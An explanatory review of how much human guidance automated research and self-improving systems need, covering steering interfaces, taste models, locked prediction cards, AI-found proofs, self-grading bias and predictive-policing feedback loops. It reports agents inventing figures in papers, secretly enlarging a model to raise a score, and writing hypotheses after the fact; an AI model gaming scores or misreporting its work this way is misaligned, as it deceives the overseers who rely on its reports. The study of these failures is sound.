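Twelve people, mostly graduate students with experience in algorithm design or optimization, compared EvoMaestro with the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search system. Each used both, on two different tasks of similar difficulty, and Liang and colleagues balanced the order. In each 25-minute task session, participants spent the first 15 minutes finding promising programs, describing their strategies and spotting weaknesses in the evaluation, and the last 10 intervening. ShinkaEvolve's interface has no controls for intervening, so participants using it wrote down what they would have done.

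Participants rated EvoMaestro significantly higher than the other interface on all eight questions they answered about both. On a seven-point scale, its mean rating was 6.2 against 4.7 for understanding the search, and 6.3 against 4.6 for usability. Median mental workload was also lower, at 3.08 against 4.25. However, participants did not feel they had performed the tasks any better, and three of the twelve had already taken part in the interviews that shaped the design.

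Liang and colleagues did not measure whether steering led to better programs. The closest evidence is a seven-day demonstration in which a co-author spent about 16 hours on a network-routing problem. After 92 programs, the co-author noticed that the best candidates used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and suggested that they keep searching until time ran out. This raised the best score from 44,000 to 44,500, and merging that line of work with a different algorithm raised it to 45,000. The final score, after more than 200 programs, was 45,800. An expert would probably notice the unused time quickly, but an unsteered search might also have found it, and there is no unsteered run for comparison.

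### Guidance at set stages

Most research agents give people fewer chances to intervene than this. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 agents by the main point at which people give feedback. In seven, people mainly judge the finished output. Four accept comments between phases such as planning and experimentation, four let people revise the research plan, and only four let people interrupt at any time.

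Letting the agent decide when to ask for help did not work well in a small trial. An agent that was given a tool for asking questions and encouraged to use it asked only one question across ten research tasks. When the instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. Every reply was an automatic message to continue, so the drop reflects the effect of interruptions without any benefit from human knowledge.

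*MOOSE-Copilot* (An and Yang, 2026), a system that proposes hypotheses in chemistry and other sciences, takes guidance from a scientist at fixed points. The scientist can supply an initial idea, choose which rough hypothesis to develop in detail, and comment on the result. An and Yang tested the system on 51 published papers by measuring what share of each paper's actual hypothesis it recovered.

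The initial idea raised the share from 11.4% to 15.4%. The share was 12.7% when the system ranked its own rough hypotheses to choose one for refinement, and 18.3% when the ranking was informed by the true answer. Four further rounds of strong feedback raised it to 27.0%. Four rounds of ordinary feedback gave 21.0%, no better than one round.

All of this feedback came from a language model playing the expert, which could see the correct hypothesis but was instructed not to reveal it. An and Yang therefore treat the results as an upper limit on what guidance could achieve in their system. A real scientist investigating an open question would not know which candidate was closest to the truth. Even with the model's guidance, the system missed almost three-quarters of the content.

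### A stored model of one researcher's taste

A language model can also stand in for a particular person. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe first using a simple research loop that proposed changes to a program and kept those that raised a score. That loop drifted into making small refinements to its current best design. They then built a new loop and ran it twice, once with a stored model of one researcher's taste and once without.

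The research concerned a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of pillars. A fixed controller moved the legs, and the loop looked for better ways to train the part that chose speed and direction. Robots trained at one density of pillars and faced six in testing, with 100 trials at each. The score was a weighted average of the success rates, from the sparsest room to the densest:

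score = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + 1.5*S*₄ + 2*S*₅ + 2.5*S*₆) / 9.

Eleven research streams worked in parallel on different training methods and combinations of them. Each started from a baseline and changed one thing at a time.

The taste model, called kkanbu, was a network of 54 statements with reasons and confidence levels. The researcher wrote 12 of them, and the other 42 came from interviews in which a language model asked questions and the researcher approved or edited the answers. One statement is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me." Agents consulted kkanbu when choosing what to read, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and what to pursue next. In the other arm, the same agents made these choices using only the instructions that both arms shared.

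| | With taste model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Own hypotheses falsified, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained policy | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 91.0 ± 1.5 |
| Streams that beat their reference, by the loop's own rule | 5 | 4 |
| The same, by a stricter statistical test | 2 | 3 |
| Experiments that adapted a robot after training | 5 | 0 |

The scores give no reason to prefer either experimental arm. The best policy (the learned rule that controls the robot) came from the arm without the taste model, but the two arms' score ranges overlap, and each range comes from only three training runs.

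That policy came out of two attempts to make the robot better at copying the path-planning program it learned from, neither of which produced the predicted result. An analysis then traced the problem to the program itself, which never stepped sideways in any of about 8.65 million recorded moments. Without being told to stop refining the student model, the agents generated new demonstrations that included sidestepping and braking, and the same model's score rose to 91.0.

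The taste model did change where the loop searched. The researcher's profile listed four places to look for improvements: data, the design of the model, the training objective, and adaptation after training. Only the arm with kkanbu tried adaptation after training, proposing a filter that limits the robot's speed when its current command would lead to a collision. Without retraining, the filter raised one policy's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in either arm. The loop had picked the best of five filter settings on the same tests that produced the final score, so 92.4 is probably somewhat too high.

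Kkanbu also carried lessons between streams. In the arm without kkanbu, seven streams separately identified the teacher as the problem before one of them acted on it. With kkanbu, a failure in one stream changed the design of another within a day. A shared log of results might have done the same, since this depends more on memory than on taste. Kkanbu's numerical predictions were often wrong, its hypotheses succeeded no more often than those of the other arm, and some of the ideas it favored led to the failures that used the most resources.

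A different researcher operated each arm, so some of these differences may come from the operators. The shared instructions already contained the core of the researcher's taste, including the demand for explanations and the extra weight on crowded rooms, so the experiment measures what a taste model adds beyond those instructions.

### Predictions that nobody can edit

In both arms, agents recorded about three-quarters of their own hypotheses as wrong, which is unusual for a system tasked with raising a score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the *experiment card*, a fixed form for each experiment. Before a run, an agent writes down the reason for the experiment, the expected result, and the outcome that would count against the hypothesis. The software locks these entries when the run starts. Later entries contain the score, the analysis and the next question. In one stream in the arm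 without kkanbu, the score improved by 2.6 points, but the hypothesis was still recorded as falsified because the card had required a gain of 3 points.

The lock limits self-deception by preventing the agent from choosing a standard after seeing the result. Suppose a change has no real effect, but each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of making it look successful. An agent that can pick the measure afterward will find at least one success 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If it has to name the measure first, the chance of a false success stays at 5%. Nobody needs to be present for the check, because comparing 2.6 with 3 takes no judgment.

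*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes the problem that the cards address. Agents given only a loose instruction to follow the scientific method wrote their hypotheses after the fact, skipped predictions, or explained away surprises. Smith then required agents to write down predictions and conditions for failure as they searched for an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA. In a test planned in advance, the full procedure scored lower than repeated independent attempts by the same model and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A prompt containing only the task and the last attempt scored highest. All of Smith's experiments used one model, GLM-4.7, but the result fits the robot experiment, where honest record-keeping and high scores also did not always go together.

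It is harder to tell how much honesty the cards add. Zhang and colleagues used cards in both arms, so the evidence that cards prevent drift comes from a comparison with their earlier loop, which also differed in other ways. Cards also don't ensure that a prediction is worth testing, so someone still has to decide which questions deserve an experiment. An agent could meet every condition by predicting only what it already knew, or fail most of them by making them too strict.

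### Direction, score and the absent researcher

Scoring can only select among the ideas that a system proposes. In the arm without kkanbu, the scoring formula would have rewarded a good collision filter, but no agent suggested one. Giving the system direction can fill such gaps, as the hint about Nikodym sets did without any change to the score, but it cannot repair a faulty evaluator. If Bérczi had pointed the search toward a more promising family of formulas and left the clock in place, the search could still have used the clock.

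A stored taste model can direct eleven streams at once, at any hour, but it can't revise its preferences. Zhang and colleagues froze kkanbu before the experiment and switched off its learning to keep its content constant, so it could only apply the positions already stored in it. By contrast, the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve kept changing what they asked for as results came in. A researcher watching the robot might likewise have decided that the score rewarded the wrong behavior, or lost interest in the question.

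It also did not check whether its advice was consistent with earlier sessions or whether anyone had followed it. When it had little basis for an answer, it was supposed to flag the answer for review. It did so nine times, refusing to answer in four cases and giving advice with a warning in the other five. A researcher in that position could have looked at the data or asked a colleague. Zhang and colleagues compared using the profile with using no profile, but did not compare the profile's answers with the researcher's own, so the experiment does not show how often the two would have disagreed.

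## What is gained and lost when a system improves without people?

The taste model in the robot experiment took the place of a researcher. Other systems run with neither a researcher nor a substitute once people have set the goal and the scoring method.

The classic success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, played against itself, and trained on the outcomes. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on experts' games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, which suggests that human examples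 can limit a system once it can find better ones itself.

### The case for leaving people out

Expert labels are scarce and expensive, and Yang and colleagues add that people's judgments may become less useful as a model approaches their level. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two disagree on 14% of the questions, and the model is right in about two-thirds of those cases, so a reviewer who always overruled the model would make its answers worse.

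Automatic systems can also work much faster than people. Since 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had been translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete version in 11 days. That version had 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

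That project started from a proof that people had already found. In October 2026, AI models found a new result about 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem. The task is to decide whether any setting of *n* on–off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2^*n* possible settings. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the algorithm on October 16 after writing 14 million tokens. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model had "no human input".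 OpenAI's model found such an algorithm the same day. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

An automatic search can also be useful even if it fails most of the time. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a Google DeepMind system attempted 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In OpenAI's October 2026 release, an AI solved 372 open problems, which was under 10% of those it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). That implies more than 3,700 attempts, and few mathematicians would take on such a list knowing they would fail to solve nine in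 ten of the problems.

Sometimes a person contributes only persistence. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and after a day and a half with about 60 subagents (copies that each took part of the job), it found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. Sumner left all the mathematical choices to the model, but without him the search might have ended after those first failures.

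### What an exact checker settles

When most attempts fail, the search depends on a verifier that rarely accepts a wrong answer. Suppose DeepMind's system had submitted one wrong proof for each of the 344 problems it did not solve. A checker that accepted 1% of wrong proofs would have let through three or four, and more than a quarter of the accepted proofs would have been wrong. At 5%, the accepted proofs would have included nearly twice as many wrong ones as correct ones. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules, so it rejects a flawed argument even when the argument is fluent.

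The verifier must also measure what people want. Lean checks the theorem written in the file, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Novaknown reports that AI models compared the two for Anthropic's 3-SAT result, and that other instances of the models that wrote the formal proof reviewed it. A model that misread the statement when writing it might misread it again when reviewing it. A human reader is well suited to this task because the statement is short even when the proof is very long. A person can read the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, and use Lean to check the 13 million lines of proof.

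Volunteers did some of this work for the 3-SAT proofs. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, and Carlos Toledo reported machine checks linking the theoretical computer in the formal proofs to the ordinary computer in the papers. OpenAI's formal theorem has a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but the bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the theorem correctly states the intended result.

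Szeider also calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm would begin to save time. On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, it tries all the settings, and no computer could store a larger input. Checking with Lean is the right test for a mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but an engineer who wants a faster program would need to time the algorithm on real problems, where it would show no improvement.

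### When a model grades its own work

Many tasks have no exact checker, and the easiest substitute is to have the model judge its own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports that self-correction gets worse when the model giving feedback has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

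A model trained on solutions it has judged itself can become more accurate and still keep such a blind spot. Suppose the arithmetic model writes 100 solutions. Eighty are right, ten contain slips such as a miscopied digit, and ten use the false digit trick. The model recognizes most slips and passes only 20% of them, but it cannot tell the trick from sound working and passes 95% of both. The training file then contains, on average, 76 right solutions, 2 slips and 9.5 tricks. The share of right solutions has risen from 80% to 87%, but the trick's share has also risen, from 10% to almost 11%. If training reproduces these proportions, later rounds remove the remaining slips and accuracy levels off at about 89%, with the trick in the other 11%.

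A judge's preference for the model's own style can do harm even when every answer is right. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more strongly. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct solutions in its usual style and 85% of equally correct ones in another. If the other style starts at 20% of the output, it falls below 8% after ten rounds of training on the passed solutions, and the system loses a method it might have needed for a harder problem.

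Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. Tayal and colleagues conclude that debate among models with the same biases tends to produce agreement without new information. Outside evidence, such as a program's error message, doesn't depend on the models' own judgments, but a model still has to interpret it and may misidentify the cause.

An experiment in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak judge can reward errors. AutoResearchClaw is a research agent that takes an idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper, for about $3 to $15 per run. Its software keeps a registry of every number the experiments produce. The software rejects any draft whose abstract or results contain a number missing from the registry. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but not change it.

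The researchers removed one component at a time and ran the system without human input on ten machine-learning topics. They ran each version three times per topic, kept the best-scoring paper, and counted a score of at least 5 out of 10 as acceptance. Three papers were accepted with the registry check in place and five without it, but a manual inspection found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. At most two were therefore free of invented numbers. The average score hardly changed, from 5.62 with the check to 5.48 without it, so anyone watching only the scores would have had little reason to worry. Keeping the best of three runs may have made the problem worse, since it gave invented results three chances to be selected.

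The grader was probably part of the system being tested. In a case study, the scores come from AutoResearchClaw's own quality gate, an automatic review near the end of the process, and the researchers name no other grader for these papers. The same tests suggest that role-play can help. Before the system writes a paper, one agent argues for the findings, another questions them and a third looks for errors in the method. Without this debate and a similar one about hypotheses, the average score fell to 4.25 and only one paper passed. But the improvement is hard to interpret if the system was again grading itself.

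### Seven levels of human involvement

Liu, Qiu and colleagues also varied the amount of human input on the same ten topics. The software inserted scripted guidance at chosen stages, with no live person involved, so the experiment tests the effect of when advice arrives rather than how people behave. A "valid" run is one that produced a usable paper.

| Mode | Where guidance enters | Valid runs (of 10) | Accepted papers | Accepted, as share of valid | Average score |
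|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 25% | 4.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 3 | 50% | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | All six of these points | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 7.27 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.03 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 42.9% | 4.86 |
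| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly as plain approval | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.19 |

Early and late guidance fixed different faults. On one topic, early guidance cut a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system could run. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements, but it could not supply measurements that an earlier failure had prevented. A good paper needs both a workable experiment and honest conclusions, which would explain why combining the two did so well. Each kind of guidance alone produced one more accepted paper than no guidance. If the two effects had simply added up, CoPilot, which combined them, would have had four accepted papers instead of seven.

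The percentages leave out 13 of the 70 runs because they produced no valid paper. Eleven of these stopped at the drafting stage, where the software does not write a paper without usable measurements. Stopping was the right response, but excluding those runs inflates the acceptance rate of a mode that fails on difficult topics. When all ten topics are counted, the acceptance rate is 70% for CoPilot, 50% for Step-by-Step and 20% for Full-Auto.

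With ten topics, chance could account for much of this. CoPilot and Step-by-Step together had 12 papers accepted in 20 runs. If those acceptances were split at random between the two modes, a gap of two or more would appear about 65% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between CoPilot and Full-Auto about 7% of the time. These estimates don't account for the modes having worked on the same topics, and a topic-by-topic comparison could be more precise. There is therefore moderate evidence that chosen guidance beats no guidance, but only weak evidence that it beats approval at every stage.

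The grading is also a problem. If the scores came from the system's own quality gate, as they did in the case study, then CoPilot's guidance reached the grader as well as the paper, because the gate is one of the six points where CoPilot takes input. In a separate test with outside graders, two AI reviewers independently scored the code, execution and analysis on 25 topics against a fixed list of criteria, and human experts scored a subset. CoPilot averaged 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596, a gain of 9%, mostly from better analysis. This test covered experiments, not finished papers, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but the smaller gain is a reason to expect less benefit than the jump from 25% to 87.5% suggests.

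It is also unclear how much guidance each mode received. The paper's text reports 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, but its table lists 6 and 23. The extra pauses CoPilot triggered when the system was uncertain might explain part of the difference, but the researchers do not reconcile the figures. They also state that every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered every stage, so it should have received everything in CoPilot's basic script plus a series of approvals. The researchers think these approvals added noise, but an approval without comments would not obviously make a paper worse, and chance could also explain Step-by-Step's lower score.

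### An experiment that tested nothing

One topic in the comparison was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly hiding part of the data during training. The system had to find out which way of choosing the hidden part works best when data are scarce. In the Full-Auto run, the results showed exactly zero estimation error and zero variation for all eight methods. A real comparison would almost certainly have shown differences, so the code had probably failed to compare the methods at all.

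An automatic check detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but the run continued. The system wrote a complete paper, and every number in it passed the registry check because the experiment had in fact produced all zeros. The registry check confirms only where a number came from, not whether it answers the question. The quality gate gave the paper a low score, 4 out of 10, but only after the system had done all the work for a useless result.

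In the CoPilot run, the system received guidance to make sure that the methods produced different outcomes, that the slowest method fit within the time limit, and that the logs supported everything the paper claimed. The new experiment compared nine procedures and found differences between them, and the resulting paper scored 8. The guidance addressed the exact fault that had ruined the automatic run. A researcher who did not yet know how the run would fail might have given less useful advice.

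A fixed rule could also have caught this failure. If every condition gives the same result, the software should stop before it writes anything. People are more useful for recognizing empty experiments that nobody has written a rule for yet.

### When approval adds information

Human involvement does not always improve results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses occurred mainly when people and AI made decisions together. Tasks that involved creating something went better, although few of the experiments tested them. Combining people and AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This fits the example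 of the reviewer with 90% accuracy overruling the model with 95% accuracy.

Those experiments used much weaker AI than today's, and most tested single decisions rather than research projects. Later evidence from research agents is mixed. Liu, Qiu and colleagues cite Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system whose developers reported that involving people at every stage improved quality. In the small trial that Emami and colleagues described, constant questions lowered an agent's score, but the replies contained no advice. The results may differ more because of what the input contained than because of how often it was given.

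A reviewer's approval is informative only if the reviewer is more likely to reject bad work than good work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad. A careful reviewer who blocks 60% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones stops 30 bad outputs and about 48 good ones. That may be worthwhile before an expensive experiment or a publication, where one bad output can do more harm than several delays. It would be wasteful before a ten-minute test that the system could repeat. A hurried reviewer who blocks 5% of both kinds only adds delay, because the approved outputs are as likely to be bad as they were before the review.

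Approval is most useful just before the system commits resources or stores something that later work will build on. Advice to cut an experiment from 240 conditions to 60 saved computing time because it came before the experiment ran, rather than after the paper was finished.

AutoResearchClaw can adapt to the researcher by pausing for approval more often at stages where they tend to overrule it and less often where they usually agree. This could spare people pointless approvals, but it also creates a feedback loop. If a tired researcher approves everything, the system learns to pause less often, including at stages where a more careful reading would have found mistakes.

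### How the balance changes with the task

In a 2025 analysis cited by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, Natarajan and colleagues argue that the right amount of human intervention depends on how well defined the task is. Recent systems differ greatly in this respect.

| Type of task | What an automatic check can establish | What it can miss | Where a person adds most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly checkable, such as a formal proof | Whether the result follows from the rules | A true answer to the wrong question | Reading the formal statement of the goal |
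| Measured by an imperfect proxy, such as a ranking score | Whether the score went up | A change that raises the score for a bad reason | Inspecting the winners and correcting the score |
| Open-ended, such as economic research | Whether the data exist, the code ran and the numbers match the records | A trivial question or a conclusion that the evidence does not support | Choosing the question and judging the answer |

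*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a system of the middle kind, which improves the ranking of search results on a large travel website. Agents propose changes, write code and train models. A single score averages six measures of how well a model predicts clicks and bookings during seven days of unseen data. Three AI models vote on which idea to try and whether to keep a change, and a scientist decides when they disagree about direction. Wu and Hsieh say this score lets the loop run without approval at every step.

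People had spent about a month on a design that raised the score by 0.118 points. Starting from that design, the automated loop added another 0.083 in about a week, using about 1,650 hours of GPU time instead of 150. The comparison is loose, because the month included building infrastructure that the loop inherited, and each figure comes from a single run. Quick trials did let the loop rescue a design that a team with a slower process might have abandoned. The design at first scored below the human one, but the agents found that its learning rate was too high, and lowering it more than doubled the design's gain over the original baseline, from 0.068 to 0.159.

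The agents also sometimes wrote incorrect code that raised the score, for instance by making the model larger without reporting it. A person could not detect these errors from the score, so Wu and Hsieh consider it essential to audit the code. The agents keep readable notes on each version for this purpose. A person can concentrate on the few changes that the loop keeps.

Physical experiments provide a check that does not depend on the model's own judgment. In *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (Feng, Ye and Fan, 2025), a language model planned experiments on two cylinders in a computer-controlled water tunnel. It predicted that a fixed cylinder upstream would reduce the vibration of the one behind it, but the measured vibrations were up to 27 times as large as those of a single cylinder. In a later series, the model predicted that shaking the front cylinder near the natural frequency of the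 rear one would increase the vibration, but the main effect was strong suppression at a slightly higher frequency.

The model first left out a necessary comparison in that series, runs in which the front cylinder did not move, but it identified the omission and added those runs in the next round. In this supervised mode, experts choose among hypotheses and plans, judge the results and give further prompts. In the nearly automatic mode, a person only picks one of five hypotheses, and another agent decides when the evidence is sufficient. Measurements can disprove a prediction in either mode, but in the automatic one a model also decides whether the experiment was a fair test.

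Economic research depends even more on the choice of question. In *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a person selects a question from the system's proposals and decides whether the finished paper deserves publication, while agents do the analysis and writing. Of 14 runs, 12 finished without further human help, at an average cost of $0.80 to $1.50.

The clearest improvement in that study came from giving the model a description of the data before it proposed questions, not from the person. With the description, 87% of its proposals were feasible, compared with 41% when it knew only the dataset's name and general subject. Many of the infeasible questions needed variables that the dataset did not contain, which software can detect. But feasibility is only a minimum requirement, and Zhu and Wang did not test whether the person chose better questions than the system would have. They could test this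 by letting the system choose in half of the runs and asking economists which papers were worth reading, without telling them who had chosen the questions.

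## How does an early bias become fixed in the data a system keeps?

In the economics experiment, a person picked one research question from a list, and nobody found out what the others would have yielded. Systems that learn from their own records also lack outcomes for the options that were rejected. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer finds out how well applicants work only if it hires them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes such a decision as a gate, because a case enters the training data only when the decision is positive. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome. If nobody from a certain group is ever accepted, the system has no outcomes for that group. It can then only extrapolate from other groups, as *Learning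 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, and the extrapolation may be wrong.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example that retraining can turn a slight bias into an extreme one. In terms of loans, suppose that 90% of applicants rent their homes, 10% own them, and all of them would repay. A model that starts with the slightest preference for owners lends only to owners and turns away all the renters. All the borrowers repay, so the bank has a perfect repayment record, and retraining on those loans strengthens the preference until it reaches the largest value the model allows. Training on all applicants would have removed the preference in one round.

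That bias both grew and stayed hidden, but one can happen without the other. A bias grows when each round increases it, as when the hurried reader passed the digit trick more often than sound working. It persists when no round increases or reduces it, as when the pass rates were equal. It stays hidden when the cases that would contradict it never enter the record. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, treat growth as the normal case and model bias like compound interest, multiplying it by a fixed factor with each new generation of models. With a factor of 1.1, it would more than double in eight rounds. But the factor is an assumption, and in experiments the growth often levels off or changes direction.

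### Two districts and one patrol

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced this process to a model simple enough to solve.

Suppose a town has one patrol and two districts, North and South, with the same true crime rate. The file starts with two recorded crimes in North and one in South. Each morning the police pick a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, so on the first day North has a two-thirds chance. If the officers see a crime, they add a record for that district, while the other district gets no new records that day. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, in which you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same color.

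The next record belongs to North with probability 2/3, which would raise North's share of the file to 3/4, and to South with probability 1/3, which would lower North's share to 2/4. On average, North's new share is

(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/4) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. The same is true after every later record, so nothing pulls the share toward the correct value of one half.

In any single town, North's share of the patrols changes at first and then settles. Its final value is random and follows the Beta(2,1) distribution, which has a density of 2*x* for a share *x* between 0 and 1 and a mean of 2/3. The chance that North ends up with more than half of the patrols is 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, and the chance that its share settles between 45% and 55% is only one in ten.

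More data do not correct the bias, because the patrols produce the data. Suppose North has 240 of 300 records. If the police have been in North on about 80% of days, two equally safe districts would produce the same split, so it is not evidence of a difference in crime. With 300 records on file, one more also changes North's share by less than a third of a percentage point. A longer history with the same imbalance makes the imbalance more likely to last. If the file starts with 20 records for North and 10 for the other district, instead of 2 and 1, the chance that North keeps more than half rises from 75% to 97%.

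The bias persists when crime rates are equal and grows when they differ. Ensign and colleagues show that if a patrol sees a crime on 10% of days in one district and 11% in the other, the police eventually go only to the second, although a fair split would be about 48 to 52. This can take a very long time, because the ratio between the two counts in the urn model doubles only when the count in the safer district has grown about a thousandfold. Starting from 100 records in each district, that would take a single patrol thousands of years. Runaway growth is a practical danger where the rates differ more, or where the software deletes old records and each new one counts for more. In a simulation with drug-use rates for two districts of Oakland, California, and records that each had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the model moved toward sending every patrol to the district with the higher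 rate, when the correct share was 56.7%.

### Predictive policing outside the urn

The Oakland figures came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that prompted the urn model. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population matching the city's residents to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. To test for feedback, they increased the observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm would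 have sent officers. The gap between its predictions for those places and for the rest of the city then widened.

This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that it did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests and does not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the Oakland data did include reports without arrests, and that willingness to report crime also varies between neighborhoods. She argued that even a representative dataset would become unrepresentative once officers started finding extra crime in the places the software selected.

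Crime reports weaken the loop considerably, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of crime reports that come from victims or witnesses at around 80%, and the share from police on the scene at about 6%. Ensign and colleagues extended their urn model to include reports. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally and both follow the true rates, the runaway disappears but a small error remains. Their formula gives the district with the 10% rate 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%, and gives the busier of the two Oakland districts about 60% instead of 56.7%.

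Reports can have their own bias, though. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports, so patrols did not distort the data. Districts where victims reported less still had fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate, because the unreported crimes were missing from the data.

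The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas, but crime there was also higher, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

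The trial was narrower in scope than the urn model. It covered burglary and car crime, which the public mostly reports, and compared software with analysts who may have shared its biases. It was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because days using the software's maps and days using the analysts' maps alternated at random in the same divisions. Crimes recorded on one kind of day could therefore affect the maps used on the other. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

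Semsar and colleagues looked for the slow loop in Baltimore's crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, the older practice of sending officers where recorded crime is densest. In their simulation, each method directed 40 or 400 officers for 300 days, and the crimes the officers detected helped decide where they went next. In half of the eight settings, the method also received reports of 40% of crimes. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven settings, but its patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight. As in the urn, a longer record slowed this drift. Patrols became less even in six settings with hot-spot maps based on the last month, but in only three with maps based on a year or more.

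PredPol's patrols drifted toward Black neighborhoods when the simulation used records of aggravated assault, but mostly toward White ones when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and leaves out any effect of police on offenders, so it can't show what would happen in the real city. It suggests that replacing the software with an older method would not remove the loop, and that people should test which group the loop will harm rather than assume they know.

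### Reweighting and random audits

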